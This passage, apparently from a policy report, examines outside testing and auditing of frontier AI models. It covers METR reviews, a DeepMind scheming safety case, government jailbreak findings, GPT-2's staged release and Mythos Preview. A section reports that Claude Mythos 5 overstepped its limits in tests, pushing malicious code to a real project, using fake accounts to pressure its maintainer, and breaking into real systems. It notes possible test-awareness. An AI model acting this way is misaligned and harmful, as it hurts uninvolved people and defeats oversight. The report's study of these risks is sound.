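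The FDA also lets much through with limited evidence. By its most common route to market, a manufacturer must show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, often without a clinical trial. *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) examined 113 recalls of devices that could cause serious harm or death. The FDA had cleared 71% of these devices by that route and 19% by its stricter one. These figures show that having one reviewer doesn't guarantee a thorough review. Far more devices take the easier route, though, so its devices aren't necessarily recalled at a higher rate.

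In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (2020), Grennan and Town tried to weigh the harms of delay against the benefits of testing, using data on stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open. They estimated that American testing requirements were close to the level with the greatest total benefit and that Europe would have gained from more testing. Better monitoring of stents after approval could have raised the benefit by up to another 24%. These results come from one type of device, and monitoring helps less when a product can't be withdrawn, as with open-weight models.

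Europe kept its competing certifiers but tightened the rules in a 2017 law that took effect in 2021. These certifiers, called notified bodies, must now make unannounced visits at least once every five years. To limit auditor shopping, a manufacturer can't apply to two of them at once for the same assessment, and must tell a new one about any earlier refusal or withdrawn application. The EU extended the transition deadlines by several years because too few certifiers were ready to handle the work.

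### The American testing centre and the White House

CAISI, the US testing centre, can't block a release, but its findings are influential. In 2026, its independence from the White House became uncertain.

The clearest account is ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. Two former government officials said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre belongs to the Commerce Department. The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why its reports on AI systems had suddenly stopped.

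A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to the same report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had six months earlier invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre, so the change may have been less sudden than it looked.

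The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. It said in a statement that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force (the administration's AI task force), had asked his scientific advisers for a report on risks and would ensure continued American leadership. The statement neither confirmed nor denied the new reporting line.

The centre was already weak. ABC News reported that it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, with no reason given (Collins 2026, *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*). The head of the centre's parent institute then took over as acting director while still running the institute.

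Critics fear that officials could soften or suppress findings that are awkward for the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money, which it needs. Nobody has produced evidence that the White House altered a test result, but without published reports, outsiders would be unlikely to notice if it did. A closer relationship with the White House does not seem to require the centre to stop publishing.

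A second reviewer inside the same administration would not solve this problem. The National Security Agency, which sets and applies the standard for one class of models, answers to the same president. The White House can affect even a foreign tester, as it showed when it asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI.

### The September accord and its auditors

The administration's main initiative on outside review relies on private auditors. On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to put strong internal controls in place and hire an "independent external auditor" to assess whether those controls work. A committee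 of each company's board will evaluate the internal and external auditors' reports.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The text allows for the steps to become law later, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described it as a start.

The original accord had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to some in December at a meeting with the Super Intelligence Force. Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By the same date, it should form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a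 meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The pledges remain voluntary, so a company that misses the December deadline faces embarrassment but no announced penalty. A company could also meet the deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who has not yet tested anything, because the auditors have no set date for finishing their work.

The arrangement looks more like the old system in Gujarat than the one that worked.

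| | Gujarat's old system | Gujarat's new system | The September accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | A random draw | The company |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | Presumably the company |
| Who checks the auditor's work | Nobody routinely | Independent engineers | Nobody specified |
| Who gets the report | The state regulator | The state regulator | A committee of the company's board |

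The accord is weaker than even Gujarat's old system in one respect. Gujarat's reports went to an agency that could punish the plant, while the accord's go to the company's own directors. The accord also sets no deadline for publishing the findings.

Auditors have raised some of these problems. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, writes that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm might help design a developer's controls and then be hired to judge them. It might also agree to leave a major risk out of the assessment, and customers could mistake its favourable report for an assessment of the whole system. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, argues that rules would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both writers' industry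 would gain from demand for accredited audits, but their concern about undercutting fits the evidence from garages and rating agencies.

Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent checks on the quality of assessments. These would help, though the developer would still choose and pay its assessor. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, is more positive and sees the accord as a path toward a standard for self-regulation, but accepts that it leaves questions open. Voluntary rules can be quicker to write than laws, and the companies could still add stronger ones before their auditors start work.

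Company auditing is a precedent. The failure of auditors and other gatekeepers contributed to the corporate scandals of the early 2000s and was a central target of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 (Lin 2026, *Green SOX?*). In 2000, the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, so Andersen could have lost much more than the audit fee by auditing honestly. The act barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and put independent directors in charge of hiring them. It also created a public board to inspect auditors' work, but companies still pay their auditors.

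The accord's board committees resemble the act's independent directors, but the accord has no equivalent of the inspections, which seem to matter. Some governments did not let the American board inspect auditors in their countries, and *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors who could be inspected with those who could not. Among foreign companies listed in the US, auditors who could be inspected warned more often that a client might fail and reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls more often.

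### Safeguards against each kind of capture

A single reviewer that depends on developers for access needs a legal right to it, including for the version the developer plans to release. If companies fund the reviewer, they should pay a levy set by law that doesn't depend on the reviewer's verdicts. The FDA's fees come closer to this than an auditor's contract does. The patent evidence also supports a waiting period before testers can join a company whose models they have reviewed, although this will make recruitment harder for an agency that already pays less than the developers.

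Political capture calls for different protections. A director with a fixed term is harder to remove for an unwelcome finding, and a multi-year budget is harder to use as a threat. Publishing a summary of every assessment by default, minus any details that would help attackers, would make interference easier to see. A second reviewer is most useful here if a different government, or at least a different branch of the same one, controls its budget and appointments.

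The Gujarat experiment offers fairly specific guidance for review by private auditors. Someone other than the developer should assign the auditor and pay a fixed fee from a common fund, and another team should repeat a random sample of the tests. A developer that changes auditors should have to disclose any earlier refusal, as device makers in Europe now must. Developers could keep the right to object to an auditor who also works for a competitor.

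Auditors can also be tested on models with known faults, since repeating tests won't reveal a danger that every tester overlooks. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed. Whoever assigns AI auditors could include such models among the real ones, pay more to firms that find the faults and drop those that repeatedly miss them.

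Random assignment needs a large enough pool of competent firms, but few organisations can currently test a frontier model for biological or hacking risks. It also gives power to whoever runs the draw and decides which firms are eligible. If a White House task force does this, a system meant to prevent auditor shopping could become another route to political capture. Publishing the eligibility rules and the results of each draw would reduce that risk, and an independent body could set the rules and run the draw.

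## What a second tester has added

Outsiders have been testing frontier AI models for several years. Since October 2025, METR, a testing institute in Berkeley, has also reviewed Anthropic's written arguments that its models are safe. Some outside reviewers have seen a company's internal documents, while others have had only a published paper. They have often found problems the developer had missed or played down, but there is little public evidence that their findings delayed a launch.

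### Agreeing that risk is low, for different reasons

Anthropic regularly publishes reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, deals partly with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The report argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It also argues that safeguards such as monitoring would probably limit the harm from a misaligned model.

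METR published its view of that argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low in July. They attributed this mainly to the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

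If METR is right, a more capable model could be dangerous even if Anthropic trains and monitors it exactly as before. A panel that only counted approvals would miss this risk, because it would record Anthropic and METR as agreeing.

The METR reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Examples left out of the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Its comments led to minor changes but didn't change the conclusions. Claude Mythos 5, which METR had tested in June, was one of the models covered, but the review came too late to affect its launch.

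In May, METR accepted another of Anthropic's conclusions but rejected the evidence for it. Anthropic had argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) objected that the survey had too few respondents, that its answer options were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a major field.

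A reviewer with the power to block Opus 4.6 before launch would have lacked some of that later evidence. Judging by the written case alone, the reviewer might well have refused a model that turned out to be safe in this respect. If a reviewer is strict, poor evidence from a developer can therefore cause false refusals as well as false approvals.

METR learned more once it had better access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access", and that the company was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. The next month, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

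The public and private versions of the August report also differed in emphasis. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public version described the speed-up of Anthropic's research from AI as "not yet" a factor of two, while the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". In Anthropic's defence, it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. Still, only someone with the private report could have told readers how close the estimate was to two.

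### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

A reviewer can sometimes find a weak argument without seeing secret documents. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company claimed that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

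DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which is roughly an understanding of what it is and of its circumstances. DeepMind then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes what six people from a British university and two AI safety groups found after spending about a day a week on the case for three months. They relied on published documents and had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim at the start and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

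Their most important objection was that severe harm may not require much stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, bad code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, a change that nobody was trying to hide got through the company's ordinary checks and did its damage before anyone could stop it.

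The examples are good but not conclusive. Both were accidents, and a firm might check more carefully for sabotage than for mistakes. The Knight Capital loss is also too small to count as severe under the reviewers' definition, which starts at $1 billion. But DeepMind had supported its claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm with only a short paragraph about how companies have fared in the past.

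The reviewers also found that DeepMind had not defined several important terms. It did not say how bad a harm had to be to count as severe, or whether the safety case covered the model alone or also its tools and memory. "Internal deployment" could have meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind also did not say what evidence would invalidate the safety case. The reviewers wanted to know this because developers are actively improving some of the abilities in question, since a model that understands its situation is more useful.

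None of this affected a release. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been available for about a year, and the reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or written it only as research. They praised DeepMind for making its reasoning unusually explicit and its tests open. That openness made the criticism possible, and a company that published nothing would have avoided it.

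### Governments and rivals as testers

In late 2024, the American and British government institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before launch. The American testers got past the Claude model's built-in safeguards in most cases, using publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Anthropic released the model on 22 October, and the joint report came out four weeks later. Neither that report nor the December report on o1 recorded any change to a launch.

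By 2025, government testers were finding faults that developers then fixed. That September, OpenAI reported that the American centre had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer. The testers could take over a user's session about half the time by combining the flaws with an attack on the model itself. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. British testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of ways around its safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic reported that it had restructured part of its safeguards after government testers found a universal jailbreak, which works on a wide range of harmful requests.

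These findings were useful because the developer could act on them quickly. A tester who reports a working attack gives engineers something to fix, whereas doubts about whether a company's methods could ever detect misalignment may take years to resolve.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released, with some safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more questions but made more mistakes. No launch depended on the results. OpenAI had released GPT-5 before the findings came out, and said that the new model improved on several of the problems.

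A rival has the expertise to run difficult tests, and if it writes its own, it is less likely to miss the same problems as the developer. It also has a commercial reason to find faults, which is useful as long as it has no vote on the release.

### The White House and the British testers

In September 2026, a dispute between governments came close to a natural experiment comparing one reviewer with two. At the start of the month, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, to a set of American organisations. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute before a release. In the same week, the institute tested OpenAI's new Astra model, which OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity capability.

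Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI soon after the agency published embarrassing findings about an earlier Mythos model, which made the timing look suspicious. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) noted that Anthropic had not explained the decision or linked it to those findings.

A different explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to hold new models back from the institute until after US testing. The stated aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior official told Politico that the developers were American companies and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and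 Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, describes the request as covering Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which had launched two days before Politico's story.

The administration then changed its mind. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, relayed a Telegraph report on 11 October that developers could again give the institute early access. Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately responded to Reuters.

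The American reason had some merit. A model that is very good at finding software flaws is dangerous in the wrong hands, and each additional holder makes a leak more likely. But a head start helps only if American agencies use it to fix their systems, and nobody has reported whether they did. The two governments could also have tested at the same time and compared results, which would have avoided most of the delay.

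The dispute showed that testing by the British institute was optional. The models of 22 September went on sale anyway, and Mythos 5.1 reached its first users without the institute's involvement. METR, another outside tester, assessed whether Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research. But this was a poor substitute for the institute's testing, because hacking is one of the model's specialities and one of the institute's main areas of expertise.

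It is much harder to say whether the missing test would have found anything. That would require both governments' findings on the same model, and CAISI had stopped publishing its research. Comparing Astra with Mythos 5.1 doesn't help much either, because they came from different companies and went to different users. The institute did lose nearly six weeks. Mythos 5.1 had been out for about three weeks when the request became public, and the reported reversal came 17 days later. The institute estimates that closed models lead open ones on hacking by four to seven months, so the delay took up a large part of the warning time that British defenders could have used.

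### Time, staff and secrecy

Outside testers often have to work quickly. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had API access for ten business days under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed off on it. METR relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Such a review can catch contradictions in the company's evidence but will probably miss anything the company has measured wrongly.

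More time might not have been enough. In June, METR (2026) gave Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to establish quickly what the model could not do. Mythos 5 solved some that had defeated every public model METR had tried. METR concluded that it could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities without writing more hard tasks. Based partly on additional evidence from Anthropic, it still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

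A two-week delay for a second test is worthwhile even if the test catches few dangerous models, as long as releasing one is very harmful. In the earlier example, a single reviewer sees 1,000 models, 50 of them dangerous, and passes 5 dangerous models and 760 safe ones. Suppose a second tester holds each passed model for two weeks, and delaying a safe model for a year is as bad as one false refusal. The delays then do as much harm as about 29 false refusals. If a false approval is 100 times as bad as a false refusal, the second tester makes up for this harm by stopping only 6% of the dangerous models that the first reviewer passed. If a false approval is only 10 times as bad, the tester has to stop 58% of them. This assumes that the tester can stop a release and never blocks a safe model.

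Staff may limit reviews more than time does. The review of DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months and covered one argument about one kind of risk for one model. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports and tested its new models. It has also run a pilot assessment across Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Working across companies lets METR compare them, but it also means several developers depend on one institute's methods and would share its blind spots.

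Deep access can also limit what a tester publishes. Anthropic says that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still disclose that material had been redacted and describe the important redactions in general terms.

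Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to put it together. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. On this view, outside experts need to be able to argue over the evidence before anyone can write a standard for auditors to apply. That is a good reason to publish more of the evidence, even if some has to stay private.

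### When the test itself causes the harm

Every extra tester also needs somewhere to run the model, and testers can lose control of a dangerous model there. In July 2026, UK AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network in a hacking exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had no cyber safeguards and had internet access, which was then the institute's normal practice. In 9 of 43 runs, it took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations.

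In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute found no real-world harm but called the incident serious. It has since improved its monitoring and the barriers around its tests (AISI, 2026), and it no longer gives models internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during exercises that another outside evaluation partner had built. The models were not supposed to have internet access, but a configuration error gave it to them.

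Extra testers are like independent releasers in that one careless tester is enough to cause an accident. If each testing site had a hypothetical 5% chance of a serious escape in a year, five independent sites would have a 23% chance of at least one. This risk is a good reason to require strict security from anyone who tests a model without its safeguards. Relying on the developer alone doesn't remove the risk, because its own test site can fail too.

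Preparing for outside review also helped to uncover one of these incidents. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins. While gathering transcripts to share with METR in August, it came across a set the search had missed that included a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

UK AISI and Anthropic also studied the behaviour from the British incident separately, and published their analyses on the same day in October. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the test in simulation for UK AISI. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.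 Models from other companies showed similar behaviour, though less prominently.

Newer Claude models attacked less often, and the two groups disagree about why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives the competing explanations as better training and greater awareness of being tested. Only better training would make the newer models safer in real use. A single group might have presented one of these explanations as settled.

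The results came too late for the launch of Mythos 5, but they may have affected later models. Cotra notes that after the year's incidents, both Anthropic and OpenAI reported slowing down reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, to improve safety. The British test was only one of those incidents, so it can't be the only reason for the slowdown.

### How often a release changed

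Some outside checks clearly led to changes, though usually not to the launch itself. Anthropic revised its first sabotage risk report during the process that led to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR (2026) expected changes to another report after its March review, and again after its May review. The strongest action came from the US government. Jones reports that in the summer of 2026, the Commerce Department raised concerns that users could bypass the safeguards on an earlier generation of Mythos. The administration banned its export and later restored access.

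| What changed after an outside check | Published cases |
|---|---|
| The developer postponed a launch | None |
| The developer strengthened its safeguards | Anthropic and OpenAI, 2025 |
| A government cut off foreign access for a time | Anthropic, summer 2026 |
| The developer revised a safety report, or planned to | Anthropic, after three METR reviews |

By this count, outside findings changed what users could get in three cases and didn't delay any launches. The export ban is the least certain of the three, because the published accounts don't establish who found the weakness. The ban also depended on a government's legal power, which METR and UK AISI don't have.

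The joint tests of 2024 and METR's tests of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 add up to four pre-release checks, none with a recorded delay. Four checks are too few to show that outside testing rarely matters. Even if outside testers delayed a third of all launches, there would be a 20% chance of seeing no delay in four.

Those four may also be unrepresentative. METR's summary for Mythos 5.1 first appeared in the model's system card, which a developer publishes when it releases a model. If a developer abandoned a model because of what a tester found, there would be no system card and perhaps no public record of the test. A developer that fixed a fault before launch might not mention it. CAISI has published few of its more than 40 evaluations. Outsiders have therefore probably changed more releases than the public record shows.

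Secrecy can also make outside reviewers look more satisfied than they are. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review but didn't. If another company had used such a right, outsiders might not know. Developers also choose most of their testers, and the developers that invite METR may be those with the least to hide.

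## Releasing in stages

A staged release splits the decision to release a model into several, each informed by evidence from the stage before. Testers can only guess who will use a model and for what, but developers can observe some of this once a first group starts using it. A developer can begin with a weaker version of the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019, or give the full model to a few users, as Anthropic did in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview.

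### What a first stage is worth

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Releasing it to everyone for a year is worth 100 points if it is safe, but does 2,000 points of damage if it isn't. The developer could instead start with a small group of users for three months. If the model is safe, the delay loses a quarter of the benefit. If it is dangerous, it does only 20 points of damage in the small group, and nine times out of ten the developer notices the danger and withdraws it. Otherwise it goes on to a full release and does another 2,000 points of damage, so the average damage from a dangerous model is 220 points.

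| Choice | If the model is safe | If it is dangerous | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone at once | +100 | −2,000 | −110 |
| Small group first, then everyone | +75 | −220 | +46 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Staging is the best choice here, but not for every model. If the chance of danger were below about 1.4%, the three-month wait would do more harm than good, and if that chance were above about 25%, the developer should not release the model at all.

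The first stage is useful only if its results could change the developer's decision. If the developer would notice a danger only half the time, three months with no sign of danger would still leave a 5% chance that the model was dangerous. That is too high to justify a full release, so the developer might as well have held the model back from the start.

If the first group has received the weights, noticing a danger after three months is too late. Some harms are also slow or hidden. Criminals who use a model to find a flaw in a bank's software will keep quiet about it, and building a biological weapon could take much longer than three months. A small group is also unlikely to reveal rare kinds of misuse. If one user in 10,000 would use a model for a serious attack, a group of 200 has only a 2% chance of including such a person, and vetting the group lowers that chance further.

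Releasing a model in stages can give the first users time to repair their software, even if the developer learns nothing from the early stages. This was the main purpose of restricting Mythos Preview, whereas OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 mainly to have time to find out how people might misuse it.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and the model could continue a short prompt with several fairly coherent paragraphs. OpenAI made it in four sizes, measured by the number of parameters (weights), and released the smallest first.

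| Parameters | Published |
|---|---|
| 117 million | 14 February 2019 |
| 345 million | May 2019 |
| 774 million (at first given as 762 million) | 20 August 2019 |
| 1.5 billion | 5 November 2019 |

OpenAI put a set of weights online at each stage, so its only protection was to release a weaker model first. This gave imperfect evidence about the larger models, which may do things a smaller one can't.

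OpenAI's stated concern was that people would use the largest model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral dissertation based partly on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, reports other reasons. Staff had been generating fake news about Brexit and celebrities on their own laptops, and its quality alarmed them. A senior member of OpenAI also said the decision was partly symbolic, because researchers would not be ready when the stakes were high if they did not start changing their publication habits while the stakes were low. In January 2019, Google researchers had mentioned realistic long articles as an exciting use of a similar model, and OpenAI wanted to shape the discussion before others released such models in the usual way.

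Between stages, OpenAI gave four outside research groups access to the larger models under a restrictive licence. One group studied how easily people fall for digital disinformation, and another how terrorists and extremists might use GPT-2. The other two studied biases in its writing and ways to detect text it had written. OpenAI also watched for misuse of the versions already online. In its final report, OpenAI was cautiously optimistic and said the feared machine-written disinformation had not yet appeared on public platforms. This was useful evidence, but it covered less than nine months, and a skilled propagandist would have tried to avoid notice.

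### The people who copied it

Releasing GPT-2 in stages worked only as long as nobody else published an equivalent. Shevlane estimates that the computing needed to reproduce GPT-2 cost roughly $25,000 to $50,000, which many research groups could afford.

In late May, a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI described Grover, a similar model trained specifically to write fake news. People in their study rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by humans. The team disagreed with OpenAI about the danger and thought researchers needed full access to develop defences, such as the detector built from Grover. The team still withheld the largest version from the public, partly to avoid upsetting worried colleagues, but shared it with researchers who asked by email. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, checked requesters lightly, by searching for each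 person's name on Google. In September the team published the largest version, on the grounds that other large models were by then available.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced in June that he had copied the largest GPT-2 and would publish the copy unless someone changed his mind. The work took him about 200 hours and used around $43,000 worth of free computing from Google. OpenAI staff called him and described possible misuse in more detail than they had made public, which shook his confidence but did not convince him. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with superintelligent AI, then argued that GPT-2 was probably not very harmful, but that the field needed to get used to letting developers take their time before someone built a harmful system. Leahy agreed completely and kept the copy to himself. The copy turned out to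 be much weaker than the original, so withholding it did more to support that norm than to protect the public.

Two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published the first rough equivalent of the largest GPT-2 on 22 August, two days after OpenAI's third stage. They had used $500,000 worth of free computing from Google, most of it wasted, and Gokaslan thought a patient person could have done it for under $10,000. In September, the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model that was easier to steer toward a chosen subject. OpenAI made its final release in November, partly because of evidence that GPT-2 was safe and partly, one of its senior members told Shevlane, because such models had spread.

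Google's cloud computing team was helping to undo the restriction by lending chips for Grover and both student projects, because papers that used its chips were good advertising. The team asked the Brown students to release their model quietly.

### What GPT-2's stages achieved

Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. For about four to seven months, someone with bad intentions could not have downloaded a model similar to the largest GPT-2. Several companies also followed OpenAI's schedule voluntarily. Hugging Face, despite its commitment to open source, promised not to release a larger model until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 held back its own version although it thought the danger was exaggerated. NVIDIA published the code for a model with 8.3 billion parameters but withheld the weights, which a member of OpenAI attributed to fear of bad publicity.

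Companies can release models in stages more easily than universities can, because they review papers before publication and can tell their staff to wait. A university has little power to stop a student from publishing a model, and publishing helps the student's career.

Critics at the time made two main complaints. The first was that GPT-2 was an ordinary step in a field where everyone used the same methods, so withholding it would achieve nothing. The Brown students supported this view by replicating the model, although withholding it still caused a delay of several months. The second was that OpenAI had shut out the researchers best placed to study the model. Some were annoyed that journalists had been able to try it first.

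The second complaint identified a real flaw. Both the Grover team and the Brown students wanted to study GPT-2 but couldn't get the access they needed, so they built their own models. Shevlane argues that having more researchers study GPT-2's risks would have strengthened the staged release. It would also have produced more evidence for each decision. In April 2019, a member of OpenAI's policy team warned a colleague that they had nowhere near enough research to decide well.

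Nobody has shown that delaying the full release of GPT-2 prevented any harm. The staged release is better evidence that AI developers can coordinate for a few months than that such coordination was necessary.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. The same skill would help an attacker, and Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block harmful requests while allowing useful ones.

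Anthropic chose the first users. It named 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

The White House soon objected on security grounds when Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more companies access to Mythos, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). Officials also reportedly worried that Anthropic might not have enough computing power. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). A month later, after further work with the government, the company announced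 a larger expansion to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) states that most of them run critical infrastructure such as power, water and healthcare, and that for most, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

The partners found flaws much faster than anyone could fix them. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities rated high or critical, according to a progress report also called *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version.

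Open-source software, which often depends on volunteers, was a harder case. Mythos Preview flagged an estimated 6,202 serious vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 projects. Security firms and Anthropic checked 1,752 and found that 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 (14%), though some patches take time to show up and the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw had not ended. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

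A head start gives little protection to software that nobody has time to repair. More restricted access to Mythos Preview would have helped the maintainers of such software less than having more people to write and check patches.

### How large the leap was

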